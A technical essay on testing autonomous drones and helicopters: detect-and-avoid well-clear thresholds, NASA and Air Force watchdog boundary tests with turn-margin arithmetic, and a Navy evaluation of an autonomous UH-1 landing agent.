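Here r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, and the range rate is how fast that distance is changing, which is negative while they approach. DMOD is 4,000 feet, or about 0.66 of a nautical mile. Simply dividing the distance by the closing speed gives a misleadingly long time when one aircraft slowly drifts towards another. At 0.7 of a nautical mile and a closing speed of 10 knots, it gives 252 seconds, although the aircraft are already nearly within 4,000 feet of each other, while modified tau gives 29 seconds.

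In a fast encounter, the two calculations nearly agree. Suppose a drone and a crewed aircraft are flying head-on at the same height and closing at 300 knots. Modified tau is about 47 seconds when they are 4 nautical miles apart and about 34 seconds at 3 nautical miles. It reaches the 35-second threshold at about 3.06 nautical miles, where the aircraft stop being well clear.

That is roughly 18,600 feet. Researchers use a near mid-air collision as a stand-in for a collision, and PX4's *Detect and Avoid*, the documentation of an open-source autopilot, defines it as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The head-on pair therefore fail while still about 37 times that horizontal distance apart. At a closing speed of 300 knots, they have more than half a minute left, enough for a second attempt if the first avoiding turn is late or goes the wrong way.

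### What a ten-second delay uses up

Suppose a drone and another aircraft are flying head-on at 150 knots each, and the system alerts the remote pilot when they are 4 miles apart. They will lose well clear in about 11 seconds unless one of them turns. The drone can turn at 3 degrees a second. If it starts turning at once, it needs about 7 seconds to change course enough for the predicted miss distance to exceed 4,000 feet. The aircraft are then still about 3.4 miles apart, and the drone passes the test.

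If the pilot instead takes 10 seconds to decide, the aircraft close by about 0.8 nautical miles, which leaves little more than a second before they lose well clear. The turn now takes about 9 seconds to produce a safe miss distance, because the drone has to turn more sharply across a shorter gap. The aircraft are not well clear for about 8 of those seconds. A tester records a failure, even though the aircraft pass around 4,000 feet apart, eight times the horizontal distance of a near mid-air collision.

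As with the late turn near the boundary, the flight fails because the decision did little to make it end safely. But a pass or fail score doesn't distinguish this encounter from one that ended 600 feet apart, so researchers also grade the severity of a loss of well clear by how far the other aircraft intruded. A test team can use that grade to decide how urgently to correct a fault, while still counting both flights as failures.

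Ten seconds is not an unusually slow response under the standards. The draft of the FAA's *Air-to-Air Radar (ATAR) for Traffic Surveillance* (2025), an order covering the radars that these systems carry, allowed 25 seconds between the radar's last available measurement and the start of the manoeuvre for most classes of radar. At a closing speed of 300 knots, the aircraft come 2.1 nautical miles closer in that time. The radar's range must cover this distance plus the distance they close during the turn.

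A newer class of radar, called B2, suits aircraft that can manoeuvre and respond faster. Its makers normally choose a delay of 10 seconds, which reduces the range needed in the 300-knot case by 1.25 miles and could allow a smaller radar. The FAA draft requires them to justify their figure. A drone with a radar sized for a 10-second delay cannot safely take 15 seconds, so regression tests on a retrained agent should measure the delay again in case the agent has become slower.

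### Staged encounters over the California desert

NASA flew its main early tests from Armstrong Flight Research Center at Edwards with Ikhana, a Predator B research drone. For each encounter, planners gave Ikhana and one or more "intruder" aircraft starting points, speeds and headings that would bring them together at a chosen time. In Flight Test 3, in the summer of 2015, Ikhana either alerted its remote pilot or flew a programmed avoidance manoeuvre by itself, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA and Partners Complete Third Phase of UAS Detect and Avoid Testing* (2015).

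An encounter has to meet the software's criteria for danger without endangering the crews, so testers usually add a safety offset in height. The definition of well clear allows this. An intruder 400 feet above the drone is inside the 450-foot threshold, so an approach from ahead can still produce a loss of well clear. The intruder is also 300 feet beyond the vertical limit of a near mid-air collision, so the aircraft will pass safely even if neither turns. The disadvantage is that the system is never tested against an intruder at exactly its own height, where an error in measured altitude could matter most.

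Virtual traffic helps to fill that gap because a simulated aircraft cannot collide with a real one. NASA linked its aircraft, simulators and control stations through a network called the Live Virtual Constructive-Distributed Environment. According to AIN's *NASA-led Effort Advances Future Unmanned Aircraft* (2016), NASA could use the network to send live flight data to displays at several centres and to run three sets of alerting software on the same data at once, one from the manufacturer General Atomics and two from NASA, called DAIDALUS and JADEM. When their results differed for an encounter, the difference had to come from the software and not from how the aircraft had flown.

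After Flight Test 3, a NASA director said that the team expected to make minor refinements to its algorithms. Flight Test 4, flown the next year, included harder encounters, with slower and faster intruders, ranging from a motor glider to a Gulfstream business jet, and with as many as four aircraft at once. AIN reported that the team planned 15 flights and 270 encounters. NASA said that the team flew 19 flights over nine weeks from 26 April 2016, and that the algorithms produced the precise alerts a pilot needed to stay well clear.

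NASA's engineers were less satisfied in their technical briefing to the RTCA committee. Twice in the JADEM tests, TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on crewed airliners, issued an order to manoeuvre when the detect-and-avoid software had given no alert. TCAS is a last resort, so the detect-and-avoid software should normally alert first. But TCAS uses its own thresholds and can issue an order while the aircraft are still well clear, so the two events do not prove that JADEM missed a loss of well clear. The engineers still concluded that the alert settings needed refining. They also wanted more work on how the software guides a pilot back to well clear after it has been lost, and on alerts that flickered on and off for intruders with older transponders.

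Nobody was at risk in either event, but the finding mattered because the two systems had acted in the wrong order. A tester could see this only by recording every alert along with the flight paths. *DAIDALUS Observations From UAS Integration in the NAS Project Flight Test 4* covers the same problem for NASA's other software, and the effect of sensor errors.

### Flying without a chase aircraft

The next step was to fly Ikhana in ordinary airspace without a chase aircraft, whose pilot would normally watch for traffic. Marston, Valkov and Flock (2018) describe the preparations in *UAS-NAS NASA 870 Ikhana UAS No Chase COA (NCC) Flights*. The team first tested the system against intruder aircraft in restricted airspace. In some encounters Ikhana had only its radar to detect the intruder, and in others a test mode forced the system to drop tracks it had built from several sensors. The third checkout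 flight needed two attempts, on 28 February and 28 March 2018, with a briefing to senior managers in between.

The FAA approved the operation that March. On 24 May, Ikhana flew the mission with a chase aircraft taking photographs, and on 12 June it flew without one. The team had defined minimum success as getting the FAA's permission and full success as completing the flight. Such a flight is a sensible way to end a demonstration, but one uneventful flight gives little evidence of how the system handles encounters, because the system is tested only if other aircraft happen to come near.

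The lessons that Marston and colleagues list come mostly from practical operation. They cover radar tracks that pop up suddenly, the words pilots use to tell controllers about an avoiding manoeuvre, a degraded control link, keeping to the assigned altitude under instrument flight rules, reporting close calls, and a mission rule for high-speed intruders. In the head-on case, a track that first appears 3 miles away would already be inside the 35-second line, and no pilot could decide fast enough to prevent a failure. Because the thresholds are partly in seconds, the distance at which the aircraft lose well clear increases with speed. If the closing speed doubles from 300 to 600 knots, that distance rises from 3.06 miles to about 5.9.

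By 2019 NASA had moved to a smaller drone, the TigerShark, with a smaller Honeywell radar. NASA's *Flight Test Series 6 Results* (2020) covers both scripted encounters and a "full mission", which a pilot flew from a ground station. *UAS Integration in the NAS Flight Test 6* (Vincent, Rorie and colleagues, 2021) reports the full-mission results. NASA measured the aircraft's turn rate, the delay in the data link, the pilot's response time and coordination with air traffic control. Measuring these delays separately matters because each has its own remedy, and better software, for example, would not shorten a pilot's wait for a controller to answer.

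NASA's analysis of the scripted encounters, *Detect-and-Avoid*, sorted them by whether the alert, the guidance and the pilot's manoeuvre had worked. It found that the pilots' decisions and the intruders' manoeuvres were leading factors when avoidance was ineffective. An agent that replaced the pilot might do better in some encounters by deciding sooner, although it could also choose badly. The intruders' manoeuvres would still be a problem, because deciding sooner would not help the agent predict that another aircraft is about to turn.

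### A smaller distance for aircraft without transponders

Flight Test 6 also involved a different definition of well clear. Many light aircraft and gliders do not broadcast their position, so a drone must detect them with its own radar. The 35-second rule would require long-range radar, and a small drone may not be able to carry one powerful enough. NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019) compared four candidate definitions, all with a vertical threshold of 450 feet.

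| Horizontal threshold | Modified tau | Chance of a near mid-air collision after a loss of well clear, if nobody reacts | Distance at which the drone must start to manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet | 15 seconds | 5% | 1.8 nautical miles |
| 2,200 feet | None | 5% | 1.9 nautical miles |
| 1,500 feet | 15 seconds | 6.9% | 1.6 nautical miles |
| 2,500 feet | 25 seconds | 3.7% | 2.3 nautical miles |

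If the chance in the third column is 5%, 19 out of 20 losses of well clear would end without a near mid-air collision even if both aircraft carried straight on. A team that waited for harm would dismiss nearly all of them. Moving from the smallest distance in the table to the largest nearly halves the risk of a near mid-air collision after a loss of well clear, but the drone must act 0.7 of a mile sooner, so its radar must detect other aircraft at least that much further away.

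McDonough's *DO-366 Appendix-C&D Update with Consideration for New A2 RDR Values* records that the committee chose a minimum distance of 2,200 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically, with no time measure. In simulations, the four candidates had been about equally safe, and the alerts had worked better without a time measure.

This choice of definition changes whether the slow pilot passes. If the other aircraft had no transponder, the same head-on pair would not lose well clear until they were 2,200 feet apart. A pilot who waited the same 10 seconds at 4 miles would still have about 34 seconds left, and would pass. A test report that a drone "remained well clear" is therefore incomplete without the definition used.

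### Risk ratios and the timing of alerts

Collisions are too rare to measure with a few hundred staged encounters, so engineers simulate very large numbers of encounters and calculate a risk ratio. This is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it, so a system that makes no difference has a risk ratio of 1. For example, 2,000 near mid-air collisions might happen in a million simulated encounters when nobody reacts. If the system prevents 1,700 of them but causes 100 new ones by turning drones into the path of other aircraft, the total falls to 400 and the risk ratio is 0.2.

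The loss of well clear ratio works in the same way but counts losses of well clear. A standard can set a maximum for both ratios, which gives developers a pass mark that does not depend on the outcome of any single flight. The European standard ED-271A follows the ratios of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), according to sUAS News' *ED-271A Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards for Detect and Avoid Traffic* (2024). It also describes how a remote pilot is assumed to respond to alerts. This assumption matters because a ratio calculated for a pilot who responds promptly is a poor guide to the ratio for one who responds slowly. Flight tests of response time can show whether the simulated pilot resembles a real one.

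ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) covers smaller drones that encounter crewed aircraft at low altitude, where the risk is lower. According to PX4, the 2023 edition defined a loss of well clear as coming within 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. The 2025 edition introduced probabilistic definitions. The requirements for passing could change again, because ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* proposes to refine the risk ratios and explain how developers can comply with the new wording.

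DO-365 also sets the timing of alerts. Each alert level has a hazard zone, where the system must give a warning, and a non-hazard zone, where it must not. Without the second requirement, a system could avoid every late alert by warning about every aircraft.

Predictions of how close two aircraft will pass get worse with distance. If the system's estimate of the direction in which they are converging is wrong by 5 degrees, the predicted miss distance shifts by about 2,100 feet at 4 miles and about 4,200 feet at 8 miles, which is more than the whole threshold. An aircraft that will pass safely can then look the same as one on a collision course. Alerting at 8 miles gives a slow pilot more time, but it also causes the drone to turn away from traffic that would not have come close. Each needless turn disrupts air traffic control's plans and may take the drone towards another aircraft. Pilots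 who get many such alerts may also wait to see whether an alert goes away, which brings back the delay that the early warning was meant to allow for.

RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022) records that, during the original work, some of the committee's own members doubted whether the definition of well clear was usable and whether equipment with no separate collision-avoidance function was safe enough. They also objected that no formal safety analysis had guided the work, and that nobody had set a top-level performance requirement from which to derive the detailed ones. The FAA responded by convening a safety panel to decide which equipment was sufficient for which operations. The objection about the missing requirement is serious because a developer can meet every rule on alert timing without knowing how much collision risk those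 rules were meant to leave.

### The standard in 2026

The current edition is DO-365C, which RTCA published in September 2022 and amended with Change 1 on 13 March 2025. RTCA (2026) says the change added the class B2 radar, with its shorter delay. A March status report by the FAA (2026) shows that the agency signed TSO-C211a on 24 February 2026. This order adopts DO-365C and its amendment as the minimum standard for new equipment. It took effect on 26 February, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*.

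RTCA plans to publish the next edition, DO-365D, in December 2026. It will add equipment using ACAS Xr, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance software that the committee is adopting for air taxis and similar aircraft. A June report by the FAA (2026) still listed the edition as in progress. The agency's own guidance on approving detect-and-avoid systems is further off. In March the FAA expected to finish the guidance based on the committee's description of drone operations by June 2027, but its June report gave a date of June 2028.

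Flight testing has shifted to the airspace around airports, where aircraft routinely fly closer together than they do en route and a definition that worked at altitude could set off constant alerts. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* describes flights the company made under an FAA contract, near the boundary between airport and en route airspace, to examine whether the system gave remote pilots suitable alerts and guidance. Reliable Robotics said a key result was further validation of how ACAS X's behaviour changes. This is a developer's account of its own system. Brandon Suarez, the vice president who praised the data's value for standards, also co-chairs the RTCA committee that writes them.

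Most drone operators do not yet fly under a general rule of this kind. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) explained in February that to fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight, an operator must get a waiver or exemption from the FAA and show how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft.

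## Airspace boundary tests on small drones at Edwards and Eglin

An airspace boundary is fixed, so a test team can calculate before a flight how much room an aircraft needs to turn back from it. This makes it easier for software to keep an aircraft inside its airspace than to keep it away from other aircraft, whose pilots may turn at any moment. The US Air Force has tried automatic containment on small drones with Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments (TACE), software from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. In tests at Edwards in 2019 and Eglin in 2023, teams sent drones towards a boundary to check whether TACE would turn them back.

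### How TACE takes control

TACE passes the agent's commands to the autopilot and sends the aircraft's position, speed and orientation back to the agent. The agent chooses where the aircraft should go, and the autopilot works the controls to get it there.

Its protective part, the watchdog, can cut off the agent and command the autopilot directly, for example to fly to a set point and circle there. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) lists four triggers: coming too close to another aircraft, losing the radio link, exceeding one of the aircraft's own limits (such as its maximum bank angle), and leaving the permitted area or entering a no-go zone.

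The test director chooses the limits and the responses before the flight. After a drone trips a limit, the director can move on to another scenario or repeat the same scenario under slightly different conditions. A repeat may help explain what happened, but it isn't a retest in the fly-fix-fly sense, because nobody has changed the agent.

For Edwards, the developers put the agent and the watchdog on separate small computers so that a fault in the agent's software could not disable the watchdog. However, the watchdog that Lutz and colleagues describe relies on position data from the aircraft, whereas the laboratory's patent, *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments* (Scheidt, 2016), describes a monitor with its own navigation equipment. If the aircraft's data are wrong, the drone could cross the boundary without the watchdog detecting it.

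The watchdog's logic can also be wrong. Lowman and Van Besien (2017), in *Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog*, describe an early simulation in which the aircraft was left adrift when its situation matched none of the states the designers had defined. They proposed using mathematical proof to check that at least one state always applies.

TACE controls the information that reaches the agent, so it can also simulate the agent's surroundings. A real drone can fly in formation with a virtual wingman or search for a virtual vehicle. If the agent swerves into the virtual wingman, the team can record a failure without putting a second aircraft at risk.

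### What the two tests showed

Lutz and colleagues report ten increasingly difficult scenarios that prepared TACE for use at Edwards. In one, two small, hand-launched Lynx drones search together for a simulated ground vehicle. One finds it and alerts the other, which flies over to help and comes too close to the first. The watchdogs then send the two drones to separate holding points. Approaching the vehicle was sensible for each drone, so a team could miss this failure by testing either drone alone. The developers used a stand-in agent for this work.

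The Edwards test unit flew the Lynx with TACE from 26 to 28 February 2019. *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* (Thuloweit, 2019) reports that TACE turned the drone back to its safe area as it approached a virtual border, and that the drone tracked a simulated vehicle without human commands. Captain Riley Livermore, who led the unit's autonomy work, called TACE's limits safety-of-flight parameters and listed flying out of an airspace boundary among them. The unit therefore treated a boundary breach as a safety-of-flight failure whether or not anyone was on the other side.

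Livermore was also involved in the test at Eglin, which used an Osprey MK III, a seven-foot drone weighing 50 pounds. According to the Air Force's account on DVIDS, *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward*, engineers programmed the agent to fly out of its assigned airspace. Each time the drone was about to cross the boundary, the watchdog disconnected the agent and sent the drone to a safe point. The team flew the drone five times over three days, starting on 20 July 2023, for a total of 2.7 hours.

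This was a sensible way to test the watchdog, since a well-behaved agent might have flown for all 2.7 hours without approaching the boundary. But the test provided no evidence that an agent can stay inside its airspace by itself, because this one had instructions to leave. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* wrongly credited the drone's AI with making the right decision, because the agent kept heading for the boundary until separate software stopped it.

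Each time the watchdog intervened at Eglin, it therefore passed the test. The intervention did not count as a failure for the agent, because the agent was not required to stay inside the boundary.

The evidence about the watchdog is also limited. Neither Air Force account gives the number of approaches, the drone's speed, the wind or the distance from the boundary at which the watchdog acted. Readers therefore cannot estimate how often the watchdog might fail, or tell whether it acted with plenty of room or only just in time.

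### How much room a turn needs

An aircraft flying straight at a boundary continues at full speed until the watchdog has detected the problem, taken control and banked the aircraft. It then needs enough space to turn 90 degrees, which leaves it flying parallel to the boundary.

In a level turn, the vertical part of the wings' lift supports the aircraft's weight and the horizontal part pulls it round. If L is the lift, m the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, V the speed, R the radius of the turn and φ the bank angle, then:

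L cos φ = mg

L sin φ = mV² / R

Dividing the second equation by the first gives R = V² / (g tan φ). A 90-degree turn carries the aircraft forward by one radius, so with a delay of t seconds the watchdog must act at a distance of at least:

distance = Vt + V² / (g tan φ)

At 50 metres a second, with a 2-second delay and 30 degrees of bank, the aircraft covers 100 metres before it turns and 441 metres during the turn, so the watchdog must act about 540 metres from the boundary.

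Speed matters most because turn radius increases with the square of speed. According to Casem's *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*, the Edwards unit flew TACE in July 2019 on a 12-foot jet that could reach about 250 knots. An earlier test that year used an aircraft flying at 30 knots, presumably the Lynx. The table applies the same delay and bank angle to both.

| Aircraft | Speed | Distance before turning | Turn radius | Total |
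|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, early 2019 | 30 knots (15 m/s) | 31 m | 42 m | 73 m |
| Worked example | 97 knots (50 m/s) | 100 m | 441 m | 541 m |
| 12-foot jet, July 2019 | 250 knots (129 m/s) | 257 m | 2,920 m | 3,180 m |

The jet is about eight times as fast as the small drone but needs more than 40 times the room. Banking at 60 degrees instead of 30 would cut the jet's total to about 1,230 metres, but its wings would have to produce lift equal to twice its weight. The same watchdog software that worked on the Lynx could therefore fail on the jet if the team kept the old distance. Casem describes the purpose of the July flight but not how well the watchdog performed.

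Wind towards the boundary adds to the distance the aircraft covers during both the delay and the turn. If a wind of 10 metres a second is blowing the 50-metre-a-second aircraft towards the boundary, the aircraft covers 120 metres in the 2-second delay. It then drifts throughout the turn and must turn through about 102 degrees, rather than 90, before it stops getting closer. The turn takes about 589 metres, bringing the total to 709. If the aircraft's measured position could be wrong by 10 metres, the watchdog must act about 720 metres from the boundary.

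The delay has to include the time between checks. Lowman and Van Besien's experimental watchdog ran its checks once a second, so an aircraft flying at 50 metres a second could travel 50 metres before the next one. In their simple example, the watchdog acts only when the aircraft reaches the edge of the box, so the whole turn would happen outside it. That rule is safe only if the team draws the box far enough inside the real boundary.

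A human operator usually adds more delay. The US Navy's Atlantic Test Range, TACE's first outside user, wanted a ground-based aid that would help a drone's operator stay within a corridor without adding a computer to the aircraft. If an operator took 5 seconds to respond instead of 2, the example aircraft would need another 150 metres in still air.

Civil operators make a similar calculation. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows guidance from the German aviation authority, adds together position errors, the distance covered during the reaction time and the distance needed for the manoeuvre. It takes the manoeuvre distance as V² / (2g tan φ), the distance in which a multicopter can stop by tilting backwards at the angle φ. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air and needs twice that distance to turn, so this figure would leave it too little room.

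### Failing an agent before it crosses

At 500 metres from the boundary, the example aircraft is still inside its airspace, but with 2 seconds of delay and a 30-degree bank limit, it will cross even in still air. A tester who waited for the crossing would record the failure several seconds after the agent had made it unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues made the same point about a minimum distance between aircraft.

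The agent should also have to turn before the watchdog acts. If the watchdog acts at 720 metres, the agent has to finish its turn before that point, and in the same wind the turn takes about 589 metres. A team might therefore require the agent to start turning by 1,350 metres. An agent that starts at 1,200 metres on a calm day fails, although it comes no closer than about 760 metres and never triggers the watchdog. Without a separate limit for the agent, the team would learn only that the watchdog wasn't needed, not whether the agent had turned in time by design or by luck.

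A fixed distance can be unfair to an agent that is flying nearly parallel to the boundary. If A is the angle between the aircraft's path and the boundary, the distance needed in still air is:

distance = Vt sin A + R (1 − cos A)

This gives the same 541 metres as before at 90 degrees, but only 109 metres at 30 degrees. An aircraft 300 metres inside the boundary is therefore too close if it is flying straight at the boundary, but has ample room if it is approaching at 30 degrees. A fairer rule would compare the room available with the room the aircraft needs on its present course. Testers would still want an allowance for a sudden turn towards the boundary, particularly if they cannot predict the agent's behaviour.

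Larger margins also leave less area for testing the agent. In a square range 2 kilometres across, a 720-metre margin on every side leaves a square only 560 metres wide. The example aircraft needs about 880 metres to fly a full circle at 30 degrees of bank, so it couldn't do so without triggering the watchdog. The team would have to use a larger range, a slower aircraft or a steeper bank, or reduce the delay.

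Under European rules for higher-risk drone flights, the operator must bring the drone straight back if it leaves an inner volume of airspace, and end the flight if it leaves the larger volume surrounding the first. A buffer beyond the outer volume can protect people on the ground. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Permit*, describe using these two volumes for flights over the German state of Saxony.

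The drone could bank at 40 degrees rather than the 30 that the German guidance assumed. At its cruising speed of 25 metres a second, the steeper bank reduces the turn radius from 110 metres to 76, which leaves more of the permitted area for normal flying. The case for a smaller margin depends on the evidence that the aircraft can make the steeper turn. For delivery drones, loss of containment is also a failure in certification testing.

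The watchdog makes the agent harder to score because, when it turns the aircraft back, testers can't tell whether the agent would have turned a second later. They could find out by giving the agent a virtual boundary well inside the real one and setting the watchdog to protect only the real one. If the agent crossed the virtual boundary, the team could measure how far past it the aircraft went.

### NASA's monitors for obstacles and boundaries

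NASA similarly separated watching from intervening when it tested its own onboard monitors on an eight-rotor drone, which flew a planned route under a commercial autopilot. On 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the monitors recorded what they would have done but were not connected to the autopilot. On another 54 flights, ending in October 2023, they could change the autopilot's flight mode. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

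One monitor checked the drone's distance from mapped buildings and trees twice a second and raised an alert if the drone came within 50 feet of any of them. The system treated every alert as a 100 per cent likelihood of a hazard and commanded the autopilot to hover. NASA therefore treated closeness alone as reason to act, whether or not the drone was about to hit anything.

*Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, an earlier paper by Ancel, Young and colleagues on the same system, also gives a scale for how close the drone came to an obstacle. The safety margin is 100 per cent at twice the threshold distance, zero at the threshold and minus 100 per cent when a collision is imminent. With a threshold of 50 feet, a drone 25 feet from a wall has a margin of minus 50 per cent. A boundary test could use a similar scale to grade how late an agent turned.

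Fifty feet (15.2 metres) leaves a fast drone little room to stop. At 10 metres a second, a multicopter might travel 5 metres between checks and need another 9 to stop if it tilted back at 30 degrees. The total of 14 metres just fits. At 12 metres a second it would need nearly 19 metres and could hit the wall. As with TACE, a threshold that works at one speed needs checking again at each new speed.

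NASA protected the boundary with Safeguard, a system that ran on its own hardware. Five times a second, it calculated where the drone would hit the ground if it lost all power at that moment. If the predicted path crossed the boundary, Safeguard sent the autopilot a command to land immediately. Without wind or air resistance, a drone flying at 10 metres a second and 60 metres up would travel 35 metres horizontally as it fell, so Safeguard would have to act at least that far from the boundary.

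The TACE calculation assumes that the aircraft can still turn. Safeguard's assumes that it can't, which suits a multicopter because it drops quickly if its motors stop. A fixed-wing aircraft can glide a long way, so a team flying one would need to predict the glide as well as the turn.

Ancel and colleagues describe two flights. On one, the monitors triggered two hovers, a return to a landing point and an immediate landing. After each response, the pilot took over and flew the drone past the hazard. On the other flight, the monitors triggered six responses, and the autopilot's built-in protection triggered one because of a weak radio signal. When two hazards occurred together, the system used the response with the higher priority, so a command to land could override a command to hover.

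These flights were meant to test whether the right order reached the autopilot, not how well the autopilot carried it out, so they did not establish that a hover order would stop the drone short of a wall or that a return route would avoid the building beside it. The buildings and crowds were virtual, and Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that this fell short of full validation. Like the Eglin flights, the tests provided evidence about the protection but very little about how an agent would behave near a real obstacle.

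### Boundary tests since 2023

The Osprey MK III flew again at Eglin in August 2025, carrying another developer's software for the first time. *Autonomy Proving Ground advances with first alternative navigation flight* (King, 2025) describes tests of software that estimates the aircraft's position without relying on GPS. These were not boundary tests, but this kind of navigation could increase the position error in the margin calculation. If the estimate could drift by 200 metres, a watchdog using it would have to act 200 metres farther from the boundary. If only the agent had to do without GPS during a test, the watchdog could avoid this by using its own GPS receiver.

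*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a more demanding boundary test on a crewed aircraft, the X-62A. The pilot deliberately steered towards a virtual boundary, and software based on control barrier functions, a mathematical way of enforcing limits, kept the aircraft inside. The software took over gradually as the aircraft neared the boundary, whereas TACE disconnects the agent completely.

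*Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026), a paper on writing such monitors correctly, includes code for a geofence monitor with a distance threshold and a time threshold of 5. If that value is in seconds, it would be too short for the 50-metre-a-second aircraft, which needs to start its recovery nearly 11 seconds from the boundary. A proof that the code is correct would not reveal this, because the error would be in the value the test team chose.

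## An autonomous helicopter's landing tests and a scale for rating pilot interventions

It is harder to score a decision that pilots make by judgement, such as where to land a helicopter in rough country, than to measure how close a drone came to a boundary. In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification* (2020), Costello, Jewell and Xu asked whether existing test methods could support a safety-of-flight clearance for a large helicopter that chose its own landing site. Costello was a US Navy commander studying for a doctorate at the University of Maryland, where Xu taught. Jewell was a test pilot at Aurora Flight Sciences, which built the system.

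The Navy had already cleared the MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, but a human operator remains responsible for it. If the MQ-8 loses its radio link, it flies to a point chosen before the flight and lands without checking the ground.

Officials who grant a naval safety-of-flight clearance certify that an aircraft is safe in the hands of a qualified pilot and that it can complete its mission. An agent can therefore be denied a clearance without doing anything dangerous, and Costello and colleagues concluded that this one would have been.

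### The helicopter and its task

The aircraft was a UH-1, a military utility helicopter that lands on skids. Aurora had modified it for the Office of Naval Research to show that an autonomous helicopter could resupply Marines in the field. Its agent, TALOS, mapped the ground using lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and searched for a landing spot that met programmed requirements.

Navy and Marine Corps pilots check an unprepared landing site using a list called SWEEP, which stands for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. Aurora programmed the agent to assess size, slope, wind and escape route, while the study left out elevation and engine power. The main requirements were:

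- the landing point had to be at least 20 metres from any obstacle
- the ground had to slope by less than 3 degrees, half the UH-1's actual limit
- the agent had to detect an object the size of an 18-inch equipment case
- if something entered the site during the approach, the helicopter had to break off and fly an escape route.

The FAA allowed the flights on condition that a qualified helicopter commander was always on board. The same test pilot served as commander and safety pilot on every flight.

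### Passing under controlled conditions

Costello and colleagues took 21 existing flights from Aurora's programme and judged them as if they had been two stages of military testing, developmental and operational. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its contract. Operational testing checks whether it can do its job in realistic conditions, and relies more on the testers' opinion.

The researchers treated six flights at the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia, between December 2017 and January 2018, as developmental tests. Aurora's team placed equipment cases around the landing areas and drove a golf cart into the helicopter's path. To pass, the agent had to land at least 25 times, a nominal figure the researchers chose themselves, and the safety pilot could not have aborted any approach because the agent had broken a requirement. The agent landed 33 times with no such aborts,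 so it passed.

However, the safety pilot had taken over during these flights. On the first, the agent chose one landing spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground, and the pilot disengaged the agent and picked somewhere better. The results still show no aborts for that flight, because both spots met all the programmed requirements.

Costello and colleagues traced this to the agent ending its search at the first valid spot. They graded it a part 2 deficiency, meaning a person has to work around it. Part 1 is for faults that could cause a major accident or prevent the mission. Part 2 seems lenient for a fault that could land a helicopter beside people. A team that had listed closeness to people as a hazard and set a minimum distance could have recorded a safety-of-flight failure on the first day.

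On the second flight, the helicopter strayed outside its planned escape route because the plan did not match how the aircraft could manoeuvre. Nothing was in the way, and the researchers again graded the fault part 2. But the agent depends on the escape route when a landing goes wrong, and the same error between buildings could cause a collision.

The two remaining faults were nuisances (part 3). Changing cargo loads could make the landing unsteady, and the helicopter hovered and landed less consistently in gusts of up to 19 knots. The researchers recommended correcting all four faults in future software, but judged that the agent could move on to operational testing before the corrections were made.

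### A water delivery among desert shrubs

The 15 operational test flights took place in April and May 2018 at Twentynine Palms, a Marine base in the California desert. Ten of them supported a large training exercise, and Marines, rather than the test team, chose where they wanted their supplies.

On one of the last flights, Marines requested water, which was critical in that location, at a site with a lot of foliage. The agent scanned the site for a place to land. Aurora had programmed it to treat anything 11 inches high as a large obstacle and to rule out the ground around it, so the shrubs made it hard to find an acceptable spot. Eventually the safety pilot disengaged the agent and landed by hand.

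Nobody was hurt, the helicopter was undamaged and the pilot completed the delivery. If no pilot had been on board, the Marines might have had to wait for their water. A qualified pilot would have seen that some of the foliage did not matter, because the air pushed down by the rotor blows tumbleweeds and small shrubs aside.

The required 20-metre margin made such a site very hard to use. If shrubs grow at random, averaging one per 200 square metres, the chance that a given point has no shrub within 20 metres is about 1 in 500. A 10-metre margin would raise that chance to about 1 in 5 and still leave more than 2 metres beyond the UH-1's rotor tips.

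On another flight, Marines had laid out sandbags on a dirt runway to show the pilot where to land, which is standard practice. The agent classified the sandbags as an obstruction and chose another spot, so the safety pilot took over and landed on the runway, where the helicopter could refuel. The agent had detected the sandbags correctly but had no rule for what they meant, so better lidar would not have solved the problem.

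The researchers counted 46 landings by the agent in the desert, although their flight-by-flight figures add up to 47. The safety pilot aborted none for safety reasons. One landing was in a full brownout, when dust thrown up by the rotor hides the ground from the crew. Costello and colleagues stated that none of the agent's decisions would have created an unsafe condition, but they still found the agent unsuitable for the mission and concluded that the Navy would not clear it.

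The researchers' explanation was that the agent could do the task under controlled conditions but lacked a pilot's judgement when it met something its programmers had not anticipated, such as obstacles, several faults at once or changes in the environment. The desert flights support this well for obstacles. But the researchers describe no flight with combined faults, and the agent handled gusts safely, if unevenly, so the rest of the claim is more a reasonable expectation than a test result.

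The agent was also a technology demonstrator that Aurora never intended for operational use. It failed partly because the contract required wide margins, which the desert sites could not provide.

### The standard and a possible retest

The operational tests had no numerical pass mark. The agent passed if the safety pilot, and later a committee of flight test experts, judged that it made the decisions a fully qualified helicopter commander would make. Senior naval officers who qualify pilots also reviewed the results, and all agreed that the agent did not meet their threshold.

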